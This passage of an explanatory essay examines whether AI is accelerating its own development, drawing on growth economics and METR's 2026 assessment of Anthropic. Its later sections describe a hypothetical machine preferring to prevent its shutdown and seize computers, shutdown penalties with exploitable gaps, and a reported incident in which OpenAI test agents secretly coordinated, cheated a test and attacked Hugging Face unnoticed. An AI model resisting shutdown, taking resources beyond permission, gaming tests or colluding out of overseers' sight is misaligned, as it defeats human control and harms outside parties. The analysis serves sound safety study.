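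Roodman's objection was that Garfinkel had mostly rejected one particular version of the hypothesis. Let Y be output and write

growth rate of Y = constant × Y^B

If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, the version Garfinkel defined and often tested. But output reaches infinity at a finite date for any B above 0, so evidence that B is not 1 is not evidence against a singularity. Roodman's own estimate of B is about 0.55.

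Garfinkel called this a completely valid criticism. He had fitted the same equation to population before 1700 and got a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That excludes 1 but includes both exponential growth and a fairly strong acceleration. Garfinkel is therefore right that the ancient data do not establish hyperbolic growth, but they do not refute it either, as Roodman points out. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky similarly calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

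The disagreement also matters less for forecasts than it might seem. Garfinkel says that someone who believes in separate jumps should ask how likely another is, given that there have been two, and he thinks a simple calculation would give more than 50 per cent. That figure depends heavily on the starting assumption because it is based on only two cases. One commenter on his post suggested instead that there may be a limited number of transformative inventions, most of which people have made in the last 200 years. Growth would then follow a logistic curve. Reliable data on the ancient world would not settle this, because both sides agree that growth sped up around the industrial revolution but disagree about what follows it.

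### The slowdown since about 1970

Recent figures are far more reliable, and they do not show acceleration. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth*, which uses DeLong's estimates, gives how long each doubling of world output took.

| Doubling ended in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

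The doubling after 1995 was taking more than 20 years when he wrote. By Roodman's figures, output doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019. The two estimates differ only slightly, and by both the doubling time has stopped shrinking.

Slower catch-up growth in poor countries explains only part of the slowdown. In the richest economies, income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up, according to a report Tom Davidson wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy. The economist Robert Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the fastest progress is over. The American economy's efficiency in using workers and machines improved about three times as fast between 1920 and 1970 as it has since. Gordon attributes the earlier gains to inventions such as electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water, which changed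 nearly every part of life. He thinks computers changed a narrower range of activities, mainly entertainment and communication.

Gordon's evidence about past growth is strong, but his forecast of slow growth is less secure, because the past effects of electricity and computers do not show how large a future technology's effects will be. Output figures also miss some improvements. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses a series that makes no adjustment for the greater variety of goods people can now buy. But this omission would have to grow steadily to hide an acceleration.

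The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He argued that whether rapid progress in computing speeds up the whole economy depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs, such as workers. If they replace workers easily, companies keep buying more computers as they get cheaper, a growing share of national income goes to the owners of machines, and productivity grows faster and faster. If production requires both computers and people, the amount of human work limits growth.

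Unlike the lists of major transitions, these conditions give tests that the hypothesis could fail. Nordhaus found that most of the signs were missing, including faster productivity growth. The share of income going to capital had risen, but so slowly that a singularity would still be many decades away. He concluded that it is not near. However, he was measuring an economy in which computers mostly helped people with their work, and the share of work that computers can do alone may not change gradually.

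Growth in 2025 and 2026 looks much like earlier growth. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast world economic growth of 3.2 per cent that year and 3.1 per cent in 2026. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a historical trend of 2.07 per cent a year, and its scenarios assume that growth follows this trend until the end of 2025 or 2026.

On the curve that Roodman draws to 2047, output should now be growing by about 8.5 per cent a year and should be $133 trillion in 2026, as calculated from his values for 2037 and 2046. Growth of 3 per cent a year since 2019 would have brought it only to about $90 trillion. His model allows for random variation, so a few slow years do not refute it, but they add to the run of low results since 1990. To return to the curve, the world economy would soon have to grow much faster than 8.5 per cent a year.

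### Researchers without births

One explanation for the slowdown is that population growth and new ideas no longer reinforce each other. Scott Alexander took this view well before his argument with Pinker, in an essay on von Foerster called *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*. He writes that economic progress had always pointed to infinite growth early in the twenty-first century, and that even an ancient Egyptian with modern methods could have worked out the date to within a century or two. This is far too confident, given how little anyone knows about ancient output. He argues more plausibly that around 1960 economic growth stopped producing more people, so the supply of new inventors stopped accelerating.

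Machines made up for part of the loss by letting each worker produce more. But they did not invent anything, and money can buy research only if there are people to do it. Alexander (2019) proposes AI that turns money into researchers as the way out. Erdil and Besiroglu described much the same loop, in which a richer economy can run more AI workers. The new loop would not require parents to have more children or take twenty-five years to raise a researcher.

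In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson explains why steady growth in the past is compatible with much faster growth in the future. Under some growth models, it is unsurprising that growth in rich countries has not risen since 1880. The same models predict that growth will accelerate if extra output can produce extra people. Someone who accepts them can therefore expect growth to stay at 2 or 3 per cent a year while people do the research, but to rise sharply if AI did it. In his Open Philanthropy report, Davidson defines "explosive growth" as more than 30 per cent a year and finds that economics gives no good reason to rule it out this century.

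This reply reconciles the singularity hypothesis with the slowdown, but it makes the long historical record less useful as evidence for the hypothesis. We cannot tell from that record, or from the lists of major transitions, whether machines could do the research that people did, or whether the returns to research are high enough to keep growth accelerating.

Published forecasts differ enormously because they rest on different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. One scenario in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* has AI adding about 0.12 per cent a year to growth for a decade. In another, world growth climbs steadily from 2026 until it reaches 18 per cent a year in 2045. Both scenarios start from the same history of economic growth.

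World output would also be slow to show the change. Christiano gives the example of an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. By the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds 10. But if it starts at a thousandth of the economy and doubles every two years, it adds about 0.04 points at first, too little to notice in national statistics, and takes around 13 years to reach a tenth. Ordinary growth figures up to 2026 are therefore good evidence that an economic explosion is not yet under way, but much weaker evidence about whether one has begun inside the companies that develop AI.

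## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining internal records at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, most of its researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. This is the best evidence so far that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but it covers only one company, which removed most of the detail before publication.

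People often confuse three claims: that AI does a growing share of AI research, that AI is improving faster than before, and that each improvement speeds up the next, so that progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped hiring people and buying chips. The table shows how some of these claims can be true without the others. It gives yearly progress, in invented units, for a company that keeps the same staff and computers while AI takes over more of its research.

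| Year | AI's share of the research | Pace unaffected | One-off speed-up | Self-sustaining loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 30% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 90% | 1 | 2 | 8 |

AI might write the programs without changing the pace of development, because everyone would still wait for the same training runs. AI tools could also double the pace once, with harder discoveries then cancelling any further gains. Only the last column shows Good's intelligence explosion, and in year 2 it is identical to the column before it. A real company also hires people and buys computers, so its pace could double without any help from AI.

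### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involved, to level 5, with no person involved. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

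Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, but Anthropic found no area of research at level 5. At that level, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system would have to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all by itself.

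Anthropic compiled the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. A rater that was equally generous in both months could not easily make a flat trend look like a rise from 1 to 26 per cent, so the share probably did rise, though its exact size is less certain.

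The share is also a poor measure of speed. If the 26 per cent that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, Anthropic would finish its research only 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be larger, because AI also helps with the rest, or smaller, if Claude leads many tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do. Around 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August, and some of them were surely doing such tasks.

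The same problem affects figures on code. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in October that its researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. Readers of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, discussed what such an increase could mean. If researchers spend half their time programming, and every project needs programming and other work in fixed proportions, even instant programming could only double the number of projects and the amount of code. A tenfold increase would then have to include a lot of code that people would once have done without. One reader described testing many more ideas but finding good ones about as often as before.

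Gary Marcus, who had earlier pointed to language models' mistakes in counting, wrote in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog* that Anthropic's figures on code showed only "faster coding — entirely under human control". This fairly describes the code figures, but it does not cover the later evidence on how fast the models themselves have improved.

Researchers' own impressions are even less reliable. In emoji polls on Slack in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the result as very weak evidence. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to the sample size and framing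 of an earlier staff survey, and noted from its previous research that people rarely answer such questions accurately.

### Is AI improving faster?

METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published by METR in January 2026, reported that this horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019 to 2025 as a whole. Later estimates put the recent doubling time at about four months. By either estimate, the horizon has grown faster since 2024 than it did before. AI-led research can hardly have caused this acceleration, because Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's research as late as February 2026.

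The time horizon becomes uninformative just when AI starts to lead research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, about the most METR could measure without new tasks. METR considers longer estimates unreliable. If a model completes most of the longest tasks in a test, the test can't show how long a task must be before the model usually fails. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

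The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids part of this problem by combining many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. In a September 2026 analysis, it found that the score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, with no clear sign of further acceleration. The computer scientist Ramez Naam, whose point about chip factories Pinker had used, argued that month in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI had improved, but not at an increasing rate. This was a reasonable reading of the publicly available models.

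METR had access to scores for models that Anthropic had not released, three of which had finished training since July. It dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A technical document for another Claude model, Haiku 5.5, had given a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to the newer, unreleased models in METR's data.

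The unreleased models matter because a single jump can look like an acceleration. In the spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, since Mythos was only one data point and might have resulted from an unusually large increase in computing power. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still show a single jump at Mythos, with progress at the old rate before and after it. The unreleased models make this less plausible because they kept to the faster trend.

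The estimate of 1.9 is less exact than its confidence interval suggests. Brinsa points out that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The scale of measurement is a problem here, as it was with chess ratings. A company that gains ten points a year and then twenty has accelerated only if a point represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

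METR also warns that Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. Part of the increase might be Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which could help explain why its pace roughly doubled while the best public score from any company kept rising steadily. The benchmarks also favour tasks with easily checked answers, so they may overstate improvement at open-ended work. METR's overall judgement therefore applies only to "well-specified tasks". It said a true rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not be surprising, and its team was not unanimous.

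### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in Anthropic's computing power for training had not caused the company's acceleration. That removes the most obvious explanation other than AI, but others remain. One researcher at the company said hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program and now try far more of them, as one would expect if AI were helping.

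METR thought that causes other than AI played a large part in the increase in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of it by October 2026. That percentage is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. Most of the help came from AI working as an assistant. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development* (2026), notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training.

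Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when it said in a public report that the speed-up from AI was considerable but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below twofold, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September technical document for Claude Opus 5.5.

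These statements are closer to METR's than they sound. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without that contribution would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI would have multiplied progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Anthropic could therefore be right that AI has not yet doubled its progress, even if METR is right that progress has doubled. The difference may matter little in practice, since neither can measure its figure to within a few tenths.

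Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish accepts that the cuts make the work harder to check but says that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. His reason is sensible, but outsiders would hear it whether the missing evidence was strong or weak.

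METR has some independence from the AI companies. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But it worked from Anthropic's records and interviews with about 15 staff, and did not test the unreleased models itself. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it a reason to appear to be progressing quickly. It also had a reason to appear in control, so it is hard to say whether its interests would have biased the figures upward or downward.

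Better evidence would come from many companies and would not depend on what they choose to disclose. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the available information as patchy and almost entirely voluntary. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose several measures that benchmarks can't replace, such as the share of research spending that goes to computers and other capital rather than to people. That share should rise if AI is taking over researchers' work.

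### Does the loop sustain itself?

Writers on this question use the same words for different things. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the terms from Good onwards and finds that most never caught on beyond their inventors. "Recursive self-improvement" did, but with several meanings. In a July note, Cunningham and another METR researcher report that some people use it for any case where AI helps produce better AI, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for research done without people (METR, 2026).

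Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would keep accelerating with no increase in staff, computing power or other inputs from outside the loop. Their test extends the condition on returns to research to cover a company where people still do part of the work.

The time needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, released in 2019, has fallen 700-fold in seven years, so algorithms have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year. For efficiency to keep growing at a constant percentage rate, each year's improvement must rise in proportion to the efficiency already reached. Whether it does depends on how past progress affects the difficulty of the next discovery, and on how much the more capable AI it produces helps to make that discovery.

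Suppose, with invented figures, that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency would by itself raise the yearly improvement by only 0.7 per cent, because discoveries are getting harder. Suppose the same gain also makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of capability raises the yearly improvement by 0.4 per cent. The loop through AI adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, for a total of 0.9. This is less than 1, so growth slows unless the company adds people or computers. If AI became twice as useful in research, the loop would add 0.4, the total would be 1.1, and growth would accelerate without either.

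From the available data, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the condition holds if each additional point on the Epoch index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents came into use. With the index rising 14 points a year, productivity would slightly more than triple each year at 9 per cent a point, compared with a sevenfold rise at 15 per cent. By this estimate, AI is speeding up its own development, but not enough to sustain the acceleration.

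The two METR researchers call this calculation a very loose first draft. It relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers. If those reports overstate the help, as the Slack polls probably do, the loop is even weaker than the calculation suggests. But Cunningham and colleagues see signs that the 9 per cent figure has been rising, and they made the calculation before METR published its findings on the unreleased models. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

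The doubling METR found does not show that Anthropic has reached a self-sustaining loop, because the company's computing power and staff kept growing throughout the year. METR found that computing power was not growing *faster* than before, so it did not cause the acceleration, but this does not show how much progress depends on its continued growth. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms have historically come along with more computing power, and that shortages of electricity or capital may slow its growth. Researchers could observe a self-sustaining loop directly only if progress accelerated at a company that had stopped expanding, and no leading company has stopped.

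METR looked for obstacles that would stop further progress within a year, such as shortages of data, computing power or new ideas for algorithms, and saw no evidence of significant ones. It was not confident in this result, because its view had changed several times as it got more information. Anthropic removed the analysis behind the result. The article by Chan, Winter, Hinton, Bengio and others does not claim that an explosion has started, and its estimates apply only once AI does all the research.

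Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, projects from Anthropic's recent data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The projection rests on very little history, and the share of work that AI leads has to level off because it cannot pass 100 per cent. Whether it levels off at 60 per cent or 99 depends on how hard the remaining tasks are, and the rise to 26 per cent gives little information about that.

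Cunningham and colleagues point out that even a self-sustaining loop could stay narrow if it improved AI's ability to find better algorithms much more than the broader abilities that the rest of the economy needs.

### Declarations that the singularity has begun

In 2026 several technology executives announced that the singularity had started. Kahn (2026) collects their statements in *Welcome to the singularity*. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on a podcast in July and called it "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". Neither quotation contains a definition or a measurement. The METR note lists Musk among those who count any feedback from AI into better AI as recursive self-improvement. By that standard, this feedback loop began long ago, and most other technologies have one too. Both men run companies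 that sell AI and need investors to fund enormous amounts of computing power, so they gain if people believe that history has reached a turning point.

Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, has the same kind of interest but made a weaker claim. He said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", which presumably means the fastest progress is still ahead.

Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, wrote to their investors in August that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st". They admitted the term is fuzzy and perhaps overused. They seem to have meant accelerating change in business, and unlike Musk and Altman, they gave figures. The number of companies formed through one of Stripe's services more than doubled, new sign-ups rose by 50 per cent in a year, and the median new customer in 2026 was earning 50 per cent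 more than the median new customer in 2025 had at the same stage.

These numbers are striking, but they cover only businesses that chose Stripe. Stripe also earns money when more businesses take payments, and the Collisons were writing to its shareholders. Kahn also cites an analysis of American census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute, in which the number of one-person firms rose by 20 per cent from 2025 while the formation of larger ones stayed roughly flat. AI may well have made it easier to run a business alone. That would be an important change, but people can follow it without difficulty, and world economic growth has not accelerated.

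Clark made the most careful case, in a lecture to economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meetings in Bangkok on 17 October, published as *Import AI 477*. Clark (2026) defines the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He also quotes Vinge's description of a point where "our models must be discarded", so he means both acceleration and the failure of prediction. He said the evidence that the singularity had begun was now convincing.

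His evidence is mainly that AI writes software better than most engineers, has helped design viruses and drugs, operates laboratory equipment, and has proposed solutions to famous mathematical problems. These are examples of what AI can do, but his definition is about how fast science moves. His claim about speed is a prediction that the pace of science as a whole "will speed up" in the coming years. He even begins by observing that research productivity has been falling for half a century. A drug that AI helped design still has to go through trials, and the number of such drugs in trials does not show that medicine is advancing faster.

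In an earlier piece with his colleague Marina Favaro, Clark used "recursive self-improvement" only for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement, and Anthropic says that this has not happened. So when he says that the singularity is here, he must mean that machines have started to help design their successors and that he expects them to go on to do it alone.

He openly calls himself both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people behind it. He co-founded a company that is about to sell shares in what might be the largest offering ever, so he has a great deal of money at stake. But the company's chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down, which seems unlikely to attract buyers. Neither fact shows whether he is right, but someone with less at stake should check his examples before anyone relies on them.

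The mathematics needs checking most. In October OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model on more than 370 open problems. Many of the papers include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even when a proof passes, a person must confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. According to Kahn, mathematicians will need months, perhaps years, to work through the papers. Until then, the claimed solutions, including the one to the Navier–Stokes problem, remain unverified.

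That backlog comes closer than anything else in these declarations to change that people cannot follow. The machine has produced arguments faster than people can check them, but this would also happen if many of the arguments were wrong. If most prove correct, mathematics will have moved faster than mathematicians could keep up with, at least for a while. That would not show whether the same ability makes AI better at improving AI.

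## Could machines supplant people without wanting anything?

People who accept that AI is speeding up its own development may still feel safe, because a machine that wants nothing seems unlikely to take anything from anyone. Searle's claim that machines have no beliefs, desires or motivations can appear to justify this confidence. To supplant people is to take over the work or the decisions that they now hold. Written out, the argument is:

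1. Machines have no desires.
2. Nothing can supplant people unless it wants to.
3. So machines cannot supplant people.

Even if Searle is right about step 1, the conclusion still requires step 2, which people who use the argument rarely state. A contributor to Edge came close to stating it in 2015 by asking, "Why on earth would an AI system want to take over the world?" Like Pinker, the contributor traces the human wish to dominate to natural selection, and compares AI to a very versatile screwdriver. In asking the question, the contributor assumes that a takeover has to begin with a wish.

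Tractors took over the work of farm horses without wanting to. The farmers who bought them wanted cheaper ploughing, and presumably few had anything against horses. So step 2 is false, even if we also count the wishes of a machine's owners.

Searle's conclusion can be read in two ways. He may have meant only that computers will not set out to destroy us from motives of their own, which follows from their having no motives. But he also wrote that superintelligent computers "rising up and killing us, all by themselves" are not a real danger. This second claim is the reassuring one, and it depends on something like step 2.

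A person can doubt that machines will have minds and still consider them dangerous. J. Mark Bishop, of Goldsmiths, University of London, argues that computers will probably never reproduce all human mental abilities, but that even machines with these limits may threaten humanity's existence.

Machines could supplant people by force, by economic competition, or because people hand decisions over to them. Competition and delegation are the easier cases, since the machines don't have to overcome any resistance.

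### Competition and delegation

A company replaces a translator when a program's translations are cheap and good enough. The only desires involved are those of the company and its customers.

In *The Myth Of AI*, Jaron Lanier (2014), a computer scientist who has worked on face recognition, argues that even this description gives the machine too much credit. He explains that machine translation became usable after researchers at IBM and elsewhere began matching new texts, phrase by phrase, with huge collections of human translations. Slang and current events change daily, so the services keep collecting new examples from millions of translators, whom they do not pay. These services still need translators, whereas buggy-whip makers lost their trade because nobody needed whips any more. In TechCentral.ie, Lanier says that the black box of an AI model contains only people, in the form of the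 data they made and the work they did.

Whether we say that a machine or a company took the work matters for deciding who is responsible and what to do about it, since companies could pay for the examples. It matters less to the translator, whose income falls either way. Lanier's point about fresh examples is now weaker in fields such as mathematics, where developers train models partly on the models' own successful attempts.

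The philosopher Daniel Dennett worries much more about delegating to machines than about a machine uprising. In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), he accepts that the singularity may be possible in principle but thinks it distracts people from a more immediate problem. He says we are about to give up control of our affairs to artificial agents that can't think, and that every step makes sense at the time. Nobody should do long sums on paper when a calculator is faster, or memorize train times that are on a phone. If a diagnostic program is more reliable than any doctor, doctors ought to use it, and a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit.

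An example with invented figures shows how hard these steps can be to reverse. A program gets 95 diagnoses in 100 right, and doctors get 90. When the doctors disagree with the program, they can't tell which of them is right, so if they always overrule it, five more patients in every hundred get a wrong diagnosis. The hospital therefore tells them to follow the program. Ten years later the doctors are out of practice and get only 80 right, so always overruling it would now give 15 more patients in every hundred a wrong diagnosis. Following the rule has made it harder to abandon, although nobody wanted to remove doctors from the decision.

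Dennett's other concern is that people credit their tools with more understanding than the tools have. He writes that the real danger is "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". The diagnostic program does its own job better than the doctors, so it is not yet an example. It would become one if the hospital, impressed by its diagnoses, also let it decide when to stop treating a patient. A machine can be given this kind of authority without having desires or much intelligence, as long as people trust it.

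Lanier answers that people choose all of this. He told UnHerd that we could use the new technologies to destroy ourselves, but that how we describe them affects how well we can handle them. Anyone who says that AI is taking over medicine overlooks the manager who wrote the hospital's rule and could still change it.

That correction is useful, but people can choose every step without choosing the outcome. A hospital that kept its doctors in practice by letting them diagnose without machines would get worse results in the meantime. A company that refuses cheaper labour may lose its customers to one that doesn't. In his reply to Searle, Hibbard expects people to use superintelligent machines to compete with each other and, caught up in competing, to neglect the dangers.

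In Shapira's interview *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, the AI policy researcher Stephen Casper is fairly relaxed about rogue superintelligence but fears that a handful of companies will use powerful AI to weaken the public. He wants to halt research on making superintelligent systems follow their creators' goals. If he is right about the companies, perfectly obedient machines with no desires of their own could help supplant most people by carrying out their owners' desires.

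### Force without malice

Lanier argues that machines can be dangerous without motives even when they use force, where motives seem to matter more. He imagines a small assassination drone that anyone can make cheaply on a 3-D printer. In one version of the story, teenagers or terrorists send out swarms of these drones. In another, an AI system takes over the printers and does the same. He says the drones are the problem in both versions, and would be even if chance directed them. He thinks societies will have to stop people from doing harm with such devices, and that the technology industry talks about AI to avoid this political question.

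Lanier is right that the victims would be just as dead whatever directed the drones, but the difference matters once people fight back. If the police seized the printers, a random process would stop, while terrorists or a machine that could plan would look for more. To supplant people, a machine has to adapt to opposition, which depends on its abilities rather than its feelings.

Hibbard therefore thinks Searle is wrong to put inner mental processes before behaviour, and that behaviour should come first. Searle had granted that it doesn't matter whether a computer flying an aeroplane is conscious. But a computer that can fly an aeroplane without being conscious can also crash one. Hibbard notes that Google worked hard to design safety into its self-driving cars, and he expects far greater dangers from computers that run the world economy and keep everybody company.

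MIRI cites the trading firm Knight Capital, where faulty code made millions of automatic trades in 45 minutes in 2012 and cost the firm $440 million. The programs efficiently did something their programmers had not intended. MIRI also compares a powerful machine to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them, just by being better at getting limited resources. If Deep Blue controlled a knight that could crush someone trapped on a giant chessboard, that person would care how well Deep Blue plays, not whether Searle would call it a chess player.

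These examples show that harm does not require malice, but none of them was a takeover. Knight Capital's programs did not stop anyone from switching them off. The examples also do not explain why a machine would resist its operators, or take things without permission, if nobody had told it to.

### Different goals, the same means

The usual explanation combines two ideas that Bostrom developed. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might aim only to calculate the digits of pi. The second, instrumental convergence, is that the same means are useful for very different goals. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had listed several such means in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), including self-protection, keeping one's goals unchanged, self-improvement and acquiring resources. By a "drive" he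 meant a tendency that will be present unless somebody counteracts it, which the machine need not feel.

Suppose a machine ranks plans only by how many digits of pi it will have calculated after ten years. It has one computer, which produces a trillion digits a year, and its operators intend to switch it off after two years. It could spend a year either getting nine more computers or making sure that nobody can switch it off, but it would calculate nothing during that year.

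| Plan | Digits after ten years |
|---|---|
| Calculate until the shutdown | 2 trillion |
| Get nine more computers, then calculate until the shutdown | 10 trillion |
| Prevent the shutdown, then calculate | 9 trillion |
| Prevent the shutdown, get nine more computers, then calculate | 80 trillion |

The machine selects the last plan. It doesn't want to survive or own computers, and the arithmetic would be the same if its task were counting grains of sand or designing medicines. Searle can deny that it wants even the digits, since a pocket calculator could rank four numbers.

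The result depends on the goal being open-ended. If the task were to calculate one trillion digits and stop, every plan would succeed, and just doing the calculation would finish first, after one year. The result also depends on the machine being able to think of the other plans and carry them out. Instrumental convergence is therefore a claim about capable machines with certain kinds of goals, and is not a reason to fear a chess program.

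Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, describes the difficulty mathematically. If a system controls many variables and its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. In the example, the number of digits depends on how many computers the machine has and for how long, but not on who owned them before or what the previous owners needed them for.

### Pinker's opposite conclusion

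Pinker accepts that goals are separate from intelligence, sometimes more emphatically than Bostrom does. He infers that an intelligent machine need not want power, so engineers can give it harmless goals. Bostrom infers that intelligence will not make a machine's goals humane, so engineers cannot count on it to correct their mistakes. Both inferences are sound and compatible with each other.

MIRI concedes that Pinker is right about final goals but replies by citing instrumental convergence, the idea that two machines with unrelated final goals may still have similar sub-goals. Some readers of Pinker's exchange with Aaronson complained that Pinker had debated AI for years without showing any familiarity with this idea.

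He answers it in a passage reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, saying that a system pursuing one goal while oblivious to all others would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a thing and give it power. Engineers set many goals at once and build in safeguards. According to IT之家, he still maintained in September 2026 that the paper-clip story confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate.

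Suppose the pi machine's designers subtract 100 trillion from the score of any plan that interferes with a shutdown. The two plans that prevent a shutdown now score −91 trillion and −20 trillion, and the best remaining plan is to get nine more computers and allow the shutdown. The safeguard works, but the machine still takes computers without permission. A second penalty for using them that way leaves only the plan the designers intended.

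Pinker is right that extra goals can make a machine safe. But each penalty covers only what the designers thought of, and their definition of "interfering" may have gaps that a clever planner would find. Adding more tasks does not help by itself, because a machine told to calculate pi and cure malaria has two uses for more computers. Russell and his collaborators have proposed a different safeguard, in which the machine is uncertain what its users want. It then has a reason to let them switch it off, because they know the goal better than it does. Pinker expects this sort of engineering, although it was a response to the worry he dismisses.

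The phrase "artificially stupid" also depends on a shift in definition. In 2015 Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and by that definition the machine that turns everything into paper clips is highly intelligent. He may prefer to reserve the word for systems that balance their goals sensibly, but calling the machine unintelligent would not make it less effective.

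His remaining claim is that nobody would build such a system and give it power. That is a prediction about companies, and an event in July 2026 is relevant to it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into software. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and cooperated on ways to cheat the test. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it.

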